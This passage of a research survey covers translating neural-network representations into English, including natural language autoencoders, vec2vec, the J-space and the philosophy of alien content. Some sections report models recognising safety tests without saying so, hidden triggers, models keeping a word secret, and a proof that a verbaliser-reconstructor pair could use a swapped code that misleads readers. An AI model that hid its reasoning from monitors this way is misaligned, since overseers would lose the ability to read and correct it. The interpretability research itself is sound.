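LAB's ratings correlate with people's nearly as well as GPT-4's do, yet the algorithm matched almost none of LAB's colours correctly. Two systems can correlate well if both place reds far from blues, but a correct match requires each particular red to relate to all the other colours in the same way in both systems. GPT-4's high matching score also suggests that human colour similarities have no strong symmetry, since a strong symmetry would have let the algorithm swap many colours.

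The experiment tested the ratings the models wrote, not their activations. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of human writing, probably mostly in English, and the participants came from an English-speaking region. The model may have learned how people talk about colours, which would be enough to produce similar ratings whatever its internal states were like.

### Translating between models of text

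Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, worked directly with internal representations. A **text-embedding model** turns a passage into a list of numbers, and gives similar lists to passages with similar meanings. Two such models usually give the same passage completely different lists. The researchers trained a translator, vec2vec, on one model's lists for a million passages and another model's lists for a million different passages, so the training data never included both models' lists for the same passage.

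Vec2vec converts each model's lists into a shared format and then into the other model's format. Its training rewards it for several things at once:

- Its translations should look like the target model's real lists. A second network tries to tell them apart, and vec2vec learns to fool it.
- Translating a list into the other format and back should return the original.
- Two passages should be about as similar after translation as they were before.

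To test it, the researchers translated a passage's list and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real lists from the target model belonged to the same passage. For models built on different underlying networks, it did for 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the pair. In one such pair, the right passage ranked about third on average. When they retrained that pair's translator without the reward for preserving similarities, the average rank fell to about 4,200, no better than chance.

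They also tried matching by distances alone, as in the colour experiment. Although this method received both models' lists for the same 8,192 passages, it matched almost none correctly when the models' underlying networks differed. The search may have missed the best match, or many passages may be too similar to tell apart using distances among only a few thousand. Vec2vec has many more passages to learn from, and must find one rule that works for all of them. It was right 81% of the time with 50,000 passages from one of the models, but only 1% of the time with 10,000.

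The method did much worse on unfamiliar material. On medical records, accuracy across different networks ranged from 1% to 60%. When one of the models was CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, it ranged from 0% to 72%. So the method works very well between models that learned similar tasks from similar human writing, but it hasn't been shown to work on a system whose experience is very different from ours.

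### A theory prompted by whales

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask when translation should succeed without paired examples. They belong to Project CETI, which studies how sperm whales communicate, but one of their examples uses Welsh. Suppose we have three Welsh sentences, "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog", and four English ones, which say that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat small crustaceans.

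"Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, as only "sharks" does in English, so it probably means "shark". "Eog" is the only other animal word that shares a sentence with "siarc", so it should mean "salmon", which leaves "herring" for "bennog". The structure here is who eats whom, rather than distances.

A translation of whale conversation wouldn't resemble ordinary English text, because whales don't discuss things like smartphones. The theory therefore requires only that correct translations be plausible. A language model can estimate plausibility. For example, GPT-3 gave a sentence about a calf nursing from its mother more than 1,000 times the probability of one about a calf nursing from its father. The method is to choose, from all candidate translators, the one whose output is most plausible overall.

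In one of the paper's two models of language, each language describes a web of facts like the one about fish. English has $n$ things to talk about and the unknown language has $r$ of them. Each thing in English takes part in about $d$ facts, the two webs agree to a degree $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and we have $m$ sentences of the unknown language. With 99% probability, the share of mistranslated sentences is at most some constant times

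$$\frac{1}{\alpha^{2}}\cdot\frac{\log n}{d}\;+\;\sqrt{\frac{r\log n}{\alpha^{2}m}} .$$

Collecting more sentences shrinks the right-hand term but not the left-hand one, which reflects ambiguities like the swap of dog and wolf. To remove these ambiguities, we need more facts about each thing or closer agreement between the webs. If agreement halves, we need four times as many facts per thing to keep the left-hand term the same. So a rich language should be easier to translate than a simple one, because it leaves fewer symmetries.

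The guarantee holds only if the candidates include a correct translator that never gives two different sentences the same translation, and if each word keeps the same meaning throughout. The paper's other model drops the condition on word meanings and assumes instead that some of the same nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", is absent from both languages. It also requires the candidate translators to be simple compared with the language, because a large enough set of candidates will include wrong ones that fit, as with Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps. The theory doesn't account for how much computing the search would take, and the researchers tested it only on small artificial languages.

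The theory explains little about concepts that English lacks. Goldwasser and colleagues define a correct translation as whatever an imaginary mermaid, fluent in both languages, would say. They suggest that if whales discussed what they perceive through sonar, she might have to translate it as "(something about echolocation)". A translator that did the same would be perfect by their definition, although an English speaker would learn only the topic. They also point out that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

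### Do networks converge?

Matching by structure works only if the structures are alike. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues offered a reason to expect that they will be. Their **Platonic representation hypothesis** is that networks converge on the same representation of reality as they become more capable, whether they learn from text, images or anything else.

Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image model treated as most similar. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both lists. This overlap tended to be higher for more capable language models. They also reported a weaker trend in *global* measures, which compare the similarities among all the items at once.

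In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations haven't converged. On some measures, the longer lists of numbers that larger models use look more alike by chance. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 48 layers each allow 2,304, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

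To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the captions among the pictures and recalculated the best score each time. They counted only the amount by which the true pairing's score exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, the correlation between a standard global measure and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the overlap of neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart those things are, and they present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis.

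Even the agreement on neighbours is fairly coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured an overlap of 0.135 on the original 1,024 items for one pair of models, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the overlap fell to 0.008. With so many items to choose from, an image model can find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The overlap stayed steady when they counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, so both models group cars together but differ on which cars are most alike.

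Whether networks converge globally is still disputed. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, linked all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length. More capable models tended to share more of these links, which looks like agreement on the overall structure. But Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and they found that these links made up about 88% of the shared ones. They also question Gröger and colleagues' result, because the trend in the global measure kept the same direction when they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones.

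A translator does not need exact distances if concepts have the same nearest neighbours in both systems. In the example with distances 2, 3 and 4, dog and wolf are each other's nearest neighbours, and cat's nearest neighbour is dog, which is enough to identify all three animals. But this method needs the two systems to share most neighbours. An image model and a language model that share one or two neighbours in ten could support only a rough dictionary, which would also fit vec2vec's trouble with CLIP.

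### Concepts that a different mind must also have

Experiments can show that two systems match, but not that the next system will. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that some concepts must carry over from one system to another. They start from the problem, which they trace to Quine, that two models of the world can make the same predictions with very different internal structures.

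Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between the parts with a **latent**, a quantity that neither observes directly. Alice's latent, Λ, is *natural* if it meets two conditions.

**Mediation** means that once we know Λ, either part tells us nothing more about the other:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

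**Redundancy** means that we can work out Λ from either part alone. In the approximate version, the uncertainty that remains is at most some small number of bits, where the result of a fair coin toss is one bit:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon .$$

By the theorem, if Alice's latent Λ is natural and Bob's latent also meets the mediation condition, then Bob's latent determines Alice's, whatever else it contains. This is because each part carries the information in Λ, and Bob's latent must include everything the parts have in common. The converse also holds. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, so anything Alice can be sure he has must be recoverable from each part alone.

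Suppose we toss a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Once we know the bias, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second, so the bias mediates. We can also estimate the bias from either batch alone, to within about three percentage points, so the bias is roughly redundant. If Alice thinks of the coin as landing heads 75% of the time, Bob might think of odds of three to one, or remember that the first batch had 750 heads. Alice's figure follows from either, at least approximately.

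The paper calculates the error for a cruder concept, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Someone who saw only the second batch could usually tell, with an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty left, mainly because of coins that are nearly fair. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias can work out the answer with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. But the answer doesn't determine the bias, since "mostly heads" could describe a coin with a bias of 51% or 99%, so the cruder concept is redundant but doesn't mediate.

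Alice and Bob don't face the problem of the swapped dog and wolf, because they see the same coin and can check which of Bob's states goes with many heads. But the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and finding it could be hard if the rule connecting their latents is complicated.

Several of the theorem's assumptions could fail between people and machines. It requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, but we often want to understand a model because it predicts better than we do. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, an earlier post by the same researchers, says they don't know how to allow for small disagreements in prediction. In the post's small test, two runs of a program that sorted about 150 irises into groups agreed fairly well. An iris's group in one run carried 1.57 bits of information,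 and knowing its group in the other run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty. But the two runs didn't make exactly the same predictions, so the theorem didn't strictly apply.

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts. The post suggests that minds will at least agree on which things are close together in space and time, which is plausible for robots but less obvious for a model that has only read text. Natural latents also don't always exist. Two parts of the world may be connected even if nothing we could learn from each part alone would explain the whole connection.

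The theorem gives us more reason to expect our concepts in machines than to expect that we already have theirs. If a human concept is natural, a machine that predicts as we do and fully explains the connection between the parts must have the information in that concept. We are guaranteed to have the information in a machine's natural concept only if our own concepts fully explain the connection. They wouldn't if, for example, the model had discovered a link between two diseases that no doctor had noticed.

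### When networks agree with each other

Two networks may share a concept that people can't understand. Pierucci and colleagues note that independently trained networks could converge on the same distinction even if it had no adequate description in human terms.

The colour experiment shows how someone could match concepts without grasping them. Kawakita and colleagues also had ratings from 257 people with red-green colour blindness, and the algorithm matched only 7.5% of their colours with those of people with typical vision. A colour-blind participant could still run the algorithm on ratings from GPT-4 and from people with typical vision, and she would get the same 91% match as anyone else, including for colours she can't tell apart.

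In the same way, a translator like vec2vec might reliably map a feature from one network to another even if nobody could say what the feature stood for. This would be good evidence that the feature wasn't an accident of one training run, but it would only give us a second way to refer to the feature, and we still wouldn't know how to interpret it.

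## Translating activations into English and back

Researchers can match features between two networks without knowing what the features mean, so they eventually need to translate them into words and check the translation. People can check a translation between human languages by having one translator put an English letter into French and another, who hasn't seen the original, put it back into English. If "my uncle's solicitor" comes back as "my uncle's lawyer", something was lost.

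Translating a letter into French and back can reveal lost meaning, but a perfect result doesn't show that the French was right. Suppose both translators learned from a dictionary that had swapped *chien* (dog) and *chat* (cat). A letter about a dog would still be about a dog when it came back, but a French reader would think the French version was about a cat.

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, used a different test on programs that had learned to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. They counted two messages as equivalent when both give the listener the same beliefs about the world. Suppose one driver's list of numbers leads another to conclude that a car is coming from the left. The sentence "I'm coming from your left" is a good translation if it would lead to the same conclusion. The swapped dictionary would fail this test, because it gives the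 reader in Paris a belief about the wrong animal. But the test is hard to apply to an activation in the middle of a language model, because it needs a listener and the activation isn't a message to anyone.

### Natural language autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a list of features and then rebuilds the activation from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces that list with a passage of English.

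Their **natural language autoencoder** has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The **verbaliser** receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation itself inserted where the numbers for one word would normally go. It then writes a few short passages, under 500 tokens in all. The **reconstructor** reads only this text and tries to produce the original activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the explanation and $\hat h(z)$ the reconstruction, training tries to make the average squared error as small as possible:

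$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2 .$$

To report how well this works, the researchers compare the error with that of a lazy reconstructor that ignores the text and always answers with the average activation $\bar h$. The result is the **fraction of variance explained** (FVE):

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their average is (0.5, 0.5). A reconstructor that always outputs this average has a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 on each activation. If the real reconstructor outputs (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), its squared error is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1 on each, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. A perfect reconstructor would score 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0.

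A verbaliser writes nonsense if it hasn't been trained on inputs where an activation replaces a word, so training begins with examples. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and listed the four or five things that a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each. The researchers trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

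The rest of the training used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to produce more of the outputs that receive high rewards. The verbaliser wrote explanations of each activation and got a higher reward when an explanation led to a better reconstruction. A penalty kept its writing close to the style of the summaries. The reconstructor was trained on the same explanations. By the end of training, the autoencoders for three Claude models had reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

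### What the explanations get right

The two parts might have developed a private code, for example by using punctuation to carry information. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. Cutting them to two or three sentences lowered it a lot, as one would expect if the reconstructor uses their meaning.

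None of this would rule out a swapped dictionary, because a faithful French translation of "dog" is still about a dog. An experiment with a rhyme is better evidence against a swap. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". So at least here, "rabbit" and "mouse" kept their ordinary meanings both when activations were translated into English and when English was translated back.

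In another test, the researchers told the model to give an odd number, but their instructions also showed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanations and steered the model in the same way, it gave many more odd answers, even though neither word appears in an answer. The researchers warn that the model's behaviour in this setup is brittle.

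Explanations can also contain information that a model fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read explanations of a few of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The activations apparently held information that the model couldn't use when asked directly.

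### Confabulated explanations

Many claims in these explanations are false. One explanation for a passage about Korean historical records included the name of a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Researchers call this fluent invention of details **confabulation**. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, but only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read explanations for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur over several tokens.

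They found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. This is surprising because deleting a true claim tends to hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so one might expect training to make false claims rarer. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three smaller open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. In the four autoencoders Anthropic had released for open models, more than 75% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation contained "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names.

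The same explanations were becoming more informative. Lek and colleagues asked a separate model questions about a text, showing it either the right explanation or one for a similar text with a different answer. For example, "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have the same topic but different lenders. The right explanation helped more as training went on. A false claim can evidently still help, just as someone who misremembers a street name may remember the part of town.

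### English carried over from home

The loss doesn't require the explanations to be readable English, or even to relate to the activation's content. In early runs without the starting summaries, the explanations sometimes became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The summaries therefore play the role of Quine's analytical hypotheses, the pairings that his linguist brings from her own language because the evidence doesn't supply them. Claude wrote the summaries from the text alone, without seeing the activations.

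Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how much these summaries matter by changing them. They first ended every summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence in under 100 of 780 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies takes up space and gives no information about which activation is present. Then they asked Claude for summaries that were related to the text but false.

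| Starting summaries | Final FVE | Claims judged true of the text at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

Training corrected a useless addition but barely a false description. One reason may be that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes that last word, reached 0.67, so most of the score may depend on a small part of the explanation.

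Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no score of this kind can reveal what the words mean. Let σ be any one-to-one rule for replacing one text with another, and σ⁻¹ the rule that undoes it. If the verbaliser applies σ to everything it writes and the reconstructor applies σ⁻¹ to everything it reads, then

$$\big(\text{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1}\big)\circ\big(\sigma\circ\text{AV}\big)=\text{AR}\circ\text{AV},$$

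where AV is the verbaliser and AR is the reconstructor. Every reconstruction stays exactly as it was, while someone who reads the text as ordinary English may now believe the opposite of the truth. This is the swapped dictionary in general form.

A swapped vocabulary resembles a proxy function, but a proxy function would pass every other test too. We can catch a swapped vocabulary by comparing the explanation with the text or by steering the model, as in the rhyme experiment. The proof therefore shows only underdetermination in these autoencoders.

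### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful round trip shows only that a text picks out the right activation. Suppose an explanation lists words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list alone may be enough to rebuild the activation. If we replaced that last claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score would change only if the new wording changed the rebuilt activation. In Pierucci and colleagues' terms, the text could be a good designation without being a good interpretation.

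Denamganaï's experiments support this for two open models. Readers of an explanation had to pick out the true account of a conversation from several alternatives. A score of 0% meant they did no better than with an unrelated explanation, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. When the alternatives described other conversations, readers scored 58% to 74% with explanations for one of the models. When the alternatives described the same conversation with one or two details changed, a language model reading the explanations scored only 12% for that same model and about 25% for the other. This reader scored at least 92% when it read the conversation itself.

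This matters most for claims about what a model believes, which nobody can check against a transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations mentioned being tested more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. They concluded that the model can recognise a test without saying so. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracked artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. Experiments with messages from real users who paste in exam questions could help separate these readings. If the explanations still mentioned a test, the state would probably be tracking the style of the prompt.

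### The part that doesn't come back

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. Several explanations for this are more ordinary than English being unable to express that share of the model's thinking.

**Training was limited.** The FVE rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of steps. Bazzani and Mossing tested models that had learned to keep a word secret, and for most of the training the verbaliser's explanations got better at revealing the word. The activations evidently contained the information before the verbaliser had learned to report it.

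**The explanations are too short to specify every activation exactly.** Five hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 8,300 bits, while an activation of 4,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes 64,000. The same limit applies to any code of that length, not just English.

Some of the variation may be noise, meaning that the model doesn't use it. A translation could leave it out without losing anything of interest.

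A verbaliser's description of an activation can be true and useful but earn no reward. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, which we can picture as north, south, east and west. "East or west" rules out half of them, but the average of east and west is the same as the average of all four, so the description doesn't improve the best single guess and earns no reward. Lek and colleagues designed a training method that does reward such descriptions. It produced fewer unsupported claims than the usual method and kept most of the gain in information.

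FVE also weights each part of an activation by its variance, regardless of how much that part affects the model's behavior. If one part has 99 times the variance of another, a translation that misses the smaller part entirely can still score 0.99, even if the smaller part determines what the model does next. So the missing 20% to 40% could be almost irrelevant, or it could include the information we most wanted.

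Different experiments would help to separate these causes.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training | Train for much longer | FVE keeps rising |
| Too little text | Allow longer explanations | FVE rises with length |
| Noise | Let the model continue from the reconstruction instead of its own activation | Its behaviour hardly changes |
| Familiar information that the reward overlooked | Use probes to look for known properties in what the reconstruction leaves out | The probes find them |
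| English is a poor code for the activation | Train another pair that may invent its own symbols, with the same vocabulary size, length and training | The invented code does much better |

Only the last result would suggest a limit of English, and even then the invented code might just be shorter, like shorthand. Researchers would have to find the distinctions that the code kept and English lost, then try to teach them to people with examples, as Schut and colleagues did with the chess grandmasters. If people learned them, English would need some new words.

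In one case, explanations of activations left out information that is easy to state in English. Denamganaï gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then ran them again without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and readers could learn little about its effect from them. Bazzani and Mossing had suspected that activations contain little information of this kind because their own test with misleading hints stopped improving early, but they used a different model and task.

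They also found that more training can make the translation less useful. At first, the explanations became better at revealing the period of a book or the method behind mental arithmetic. Later they became worse at both, even as the reconstructions kept improving. The verbaliser may have replaced these remarks with others that helped the reconstructor more.

### The part that is ready to become words

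A different approach is to ask which parts of an activation the model itself could put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, measures how a small change to an activation affects everything the model might go on to say. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

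the average effect of a change at position $t$ on the last layer at that position and every later position $t'$, over a thousand texts. Combining this with the step that turns the last layer into words gives one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Averaging over many texts matters because it picks out what the model is generally poised to say, whether or not it is about to say it. The **J-space** consists of the activations that we can build by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

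The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of its variance, but it had a large effect on the model's answers. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "soccer" was active just before the answer. Swapping it for "rugby" made the model say "Rugby". The researchers then split the model's full representations of many concepts into the part inside the J-space, typically 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping only the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest at the same strength.

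Unspoken steps in reasoning also depend on the J-space. The model answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changes the answer to 6, although neither the question nor the answer names either animal.

These results show that variance explained can be a very misleading measure of a translation. An autoencoder with an FVE of 0.8 could in principle have missed the entire J-space, along with everything the model was ready to report.

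The other 90% or more may not be beyond words, because the model can use correct grammar and recall simple facts without the J-space, and one experiment shows that it can also keep count without it. The researchers gave the model text with lines of a regular length. When the model continued the text, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, yet no numbers appeared in the J-space. When they asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer. Changing the same numbers while the model was continuing the text did not affect where it broke the lines, so the model can use a count without having it ready to report.

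People also can't report how their eyes and brains find the edges of a face, but scientists can describe a good deal of it from outside. In a commentary on the Anthropic research, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close parallels between the J-space and the "global neuronal workspace", a proposed brain system that makes some information available for report. They also discuss the limits of the comparison.

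A verbaliser may inherit its model's blind spots, since it starts as a copy of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the case of a model with a hidden trigger that sets off unwanted behaviour. The model might be unable to say what the trigger is, and so might its verbaliser, even if the trigger is an ordinary phrase that other tools could find.

The J-space is limited too, because each direction in it corresponds to a single token. It can leave out a familiar concept that takes several words to express, and it can't include a concept that has no word. In the experiment with line lengths, the researchers could look outside the J-space, but as with a probe, they could find only what they had thought to test for.

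## Arguments that some machine distinctions have no human counterpart

Probes, natural language autoencoders and the J-space all depend on human labels or words, so none of them could easily reveal a distinction that people have no words for. Several philosophers and AI researchers argue that machines could have such distinctions. Some think we would only need new words for them, while others think human minds might be unable to understand what those words meant.

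### A factor nobody can name

*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) introduces **alien content**, which is content that humans do not, or cannot, express. In its example, people in one community are dying younger and nobody can work out why. Officials give a data-mining system everything they have, including hospital records, weather reports, court rulings and traffic data. The system identifies a crucial factor and points to some examples of it: a few hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, which would only need a name, or it might be something that no combination of our existing words describes.

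In this case we at least know that the system is dividing things into two groups, so we could study more examples and perhaps learn to recognise the factor. Cappelen and Dever then imagine a harder case, a system that draws maps and keeps redesigning its methods. It abandons ordinary geometry, mixes distance with time and politics, and makes each symbol's meaning depend on all the others, until people can no longer tell that it is drawing maps. Familiar words could also have alien content. If a language model's sentences mean anything, they might express complicated limits on probabilities instead of stating facts.

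A follower of Quine or Davidson might reply that a patient translator could always produce some translation. Cappelen and Dever answer that we might see that a system is sorting things intelligently and still find that none of our categories sort them the same way. They add that radical interpretation might never get started, because it relies on beliefs, desires or rational action, which an AI system might not have.

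The first answer fits the evidence from interventions, which can confirm that a network uses a division before anyone can describe it. But it establishes only that our present categories don't match the network's. The second answer is riskier, because Davidson would take a lack of beliefs and desires as a reason to doubt that the system has any content to translate.

### Where the meaning would come from

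Cappelen and Dever therefore need to explain how a system so unlike us could mean anything. **Metasemantics** asks what makes words and other representations mean what they do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that meaning depends on the speaker's intentions. On another theory, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because each speaker picked up the name from an earlier one, in a chain that leads back to him. A system has an **alien metasemantics** if its states get their meaning in some way that human words don't. GPT-3, for example, learned from text collected by the web archive Common Crawl, and the archive's methods of extracting and storing text might help determine what "snow is white" means in the model's output. The sentence could still have an ordinary meaning, because an unusual source of meaning doesn't guarantee unusual content.

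Without some limit, this idea would let anything mean anything. Suppose Alex claims that a pet rock is saying it's snowing. Beth objects that a rock has no beliefs or intentions and doesn't take part in conventions. Alex replies that those are human sources of meaning, and that rocks get theirs from the position of their quartz crystals.

Cappelen and Dever answer Alex by comparing meaning with recession. A society without money or banks could still have a recession if people bartered less, because that would slow its economy. It couldn't have one just because everyone needed a haircut. Similarly, a source of meaning has to explain how a state can do what content does, such as help us make sense of a system's actions or judge how well it is doing. The positions of the crystals don't explain this. A system that guides the economy might pass this test, even if its outputs represented something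 as odd as probabilities over strategies in games it plays against other systems.

This test also limits how alien content can be. The less a state's role resembles the role of content in human life, the weaker our grounds for saying that it has content. Cappelen and Dever suggest that we could then look for a similarity at a higher level, by asking why a given fact counts as a source of meaning, then why *that* is so, and so on for as many levels as needed. In *AI and Alien Languages*, the philosopher Matti Eklund doubts that meaning could depend on such an endless chain. He would prefer one general theory of meaning that covers people and machines as special cases. That seems simpler, though we would still have to say what a state must do to count as having content.

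### Dealing with contents we lack

Even if an AI system had contents that we lack, Cappelen and Dever think we could communicate with it to some extent. One method is **bridging**, in which we pair its contents with suitable ones of our own. A description of a painting leaves a lot out, but it can tell us who is in the picture and what they are doing. We can also bridge different kinds of content. "Ouch" expresses pain without stating a fact, so someone who treated every "ouch" as the statement "I am in pain" would get the meaning slightly wrong but would still know when to help.

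The other method is **integration**, in which we adopt the alien contents ourselves. Suppose the data-mining system flashes a red light whenever it detects its mysterious factor. We could define "gloobish" as "having the feature that makes the red light flash", but this would achieve very little. We could just as easily define "iliadic" as meaning whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek, and we would learn no Greek by doing so.

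Cappelen and Dever want "gloobish" to mean the feature itself, with no mention of a light. We often borrow meanings from experts in this way. But perhaps we can only because we think the experts know more than we do, and an AI system may not know anything.

Even if we successfully borrowed the word "gloobish", we might be able to talk about the factor without understanding it. Many people have heard of gluons from physicists and can use the word to refer to them, but couldn't say what a gluon is.

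### Languages with different kinds of expression

Eklund reserves "alien" for languages with different *kinds* of expression from ours. Some might build sentences out of parts that are neither names nor predicates. Others might have no sentences in the ordinary sense, because nothing said in them would be true or false. A missing word is not enough to make a language alien, since even a predicate as odd as "grue" is used in sentences just as "green" is.

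Propositional logic treats simple sentences as units and joins them with words such as "and" and "not". Predicate logic adds new kinds of expression, including names, predicates and words such as "every". From "Every whale is a mammal" and "Moby Dick is a whale", we can infer that Moby Dick is a mammal. This inference isn't valid in propositional logic, which represents the three sentences as three unrelated letters. Eklund (2024), in *Three Kinds of Alienness*, describes predicate logic as alien relative to propositional logic. A language would be alien without qualification if it differed in this way from every familiar language.

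Eklund's book *Alien Structure* (2024) opens with an explorer who visits a planet whose inhabitants have successful science but no nouns, verbs or adjectives. They learn when to use English sentences but can't believe these sentences are ever true, because they find it incredible that the world could contain objects with properties. Perhaps the world also has features that only a language like theirs could properly present. Eklund calls such features **alien structure**.

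It is hard to give a convincing example of such a language. If every word in a language belonged to the same category, "Socrates Plato" could be a complete sentence. This looks very strange until someone explains that it means Socrates stands in a certain relation to Plato. An example may be a familiar language in disguise if we can explain it, or meaningless if we can't. Eklund accepts that this makes it difficult to argue from examples. His own argument is mainly a challenge to explain why there shouldn't be such languages. Mahant (2025), in a review of *Alien Structure*, quotes him as saying that it would be a miracle if every possible language were among those we find familiar.

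That is a good reason not to assume that alien languages are impossible, but it gives us no way to recognise one. Mahant points out that if strange-looking sentences can have ordinary contents, then ordinary English sentences could have alien ones. To tell which kind of content a sentence has, we would need to know how a community's conventions and mental abilities connect its sentences to their contents.

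Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition hold that people learn language with the help of innate, language-specific structures, while neural networks use general learning methods. Eklund suggests that if these linguists are right, a network's sentences might resemble ours but have a different underlying structure, and a language that networks invented for themselves might not have our kind of structure at all.

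Eklund stresses how speculative this is, because a general learner could also learn the structure that human sentences have. Some evidence suggests that networks do. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Hewitt and Manning, who recovered the branching grammatical structure of sentences from a language model's representations. The markers that link Bob to Peru and Alice to Laos also look like a fairly ordinary way to connect a person with a place.

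### Borrowing a word from the angels

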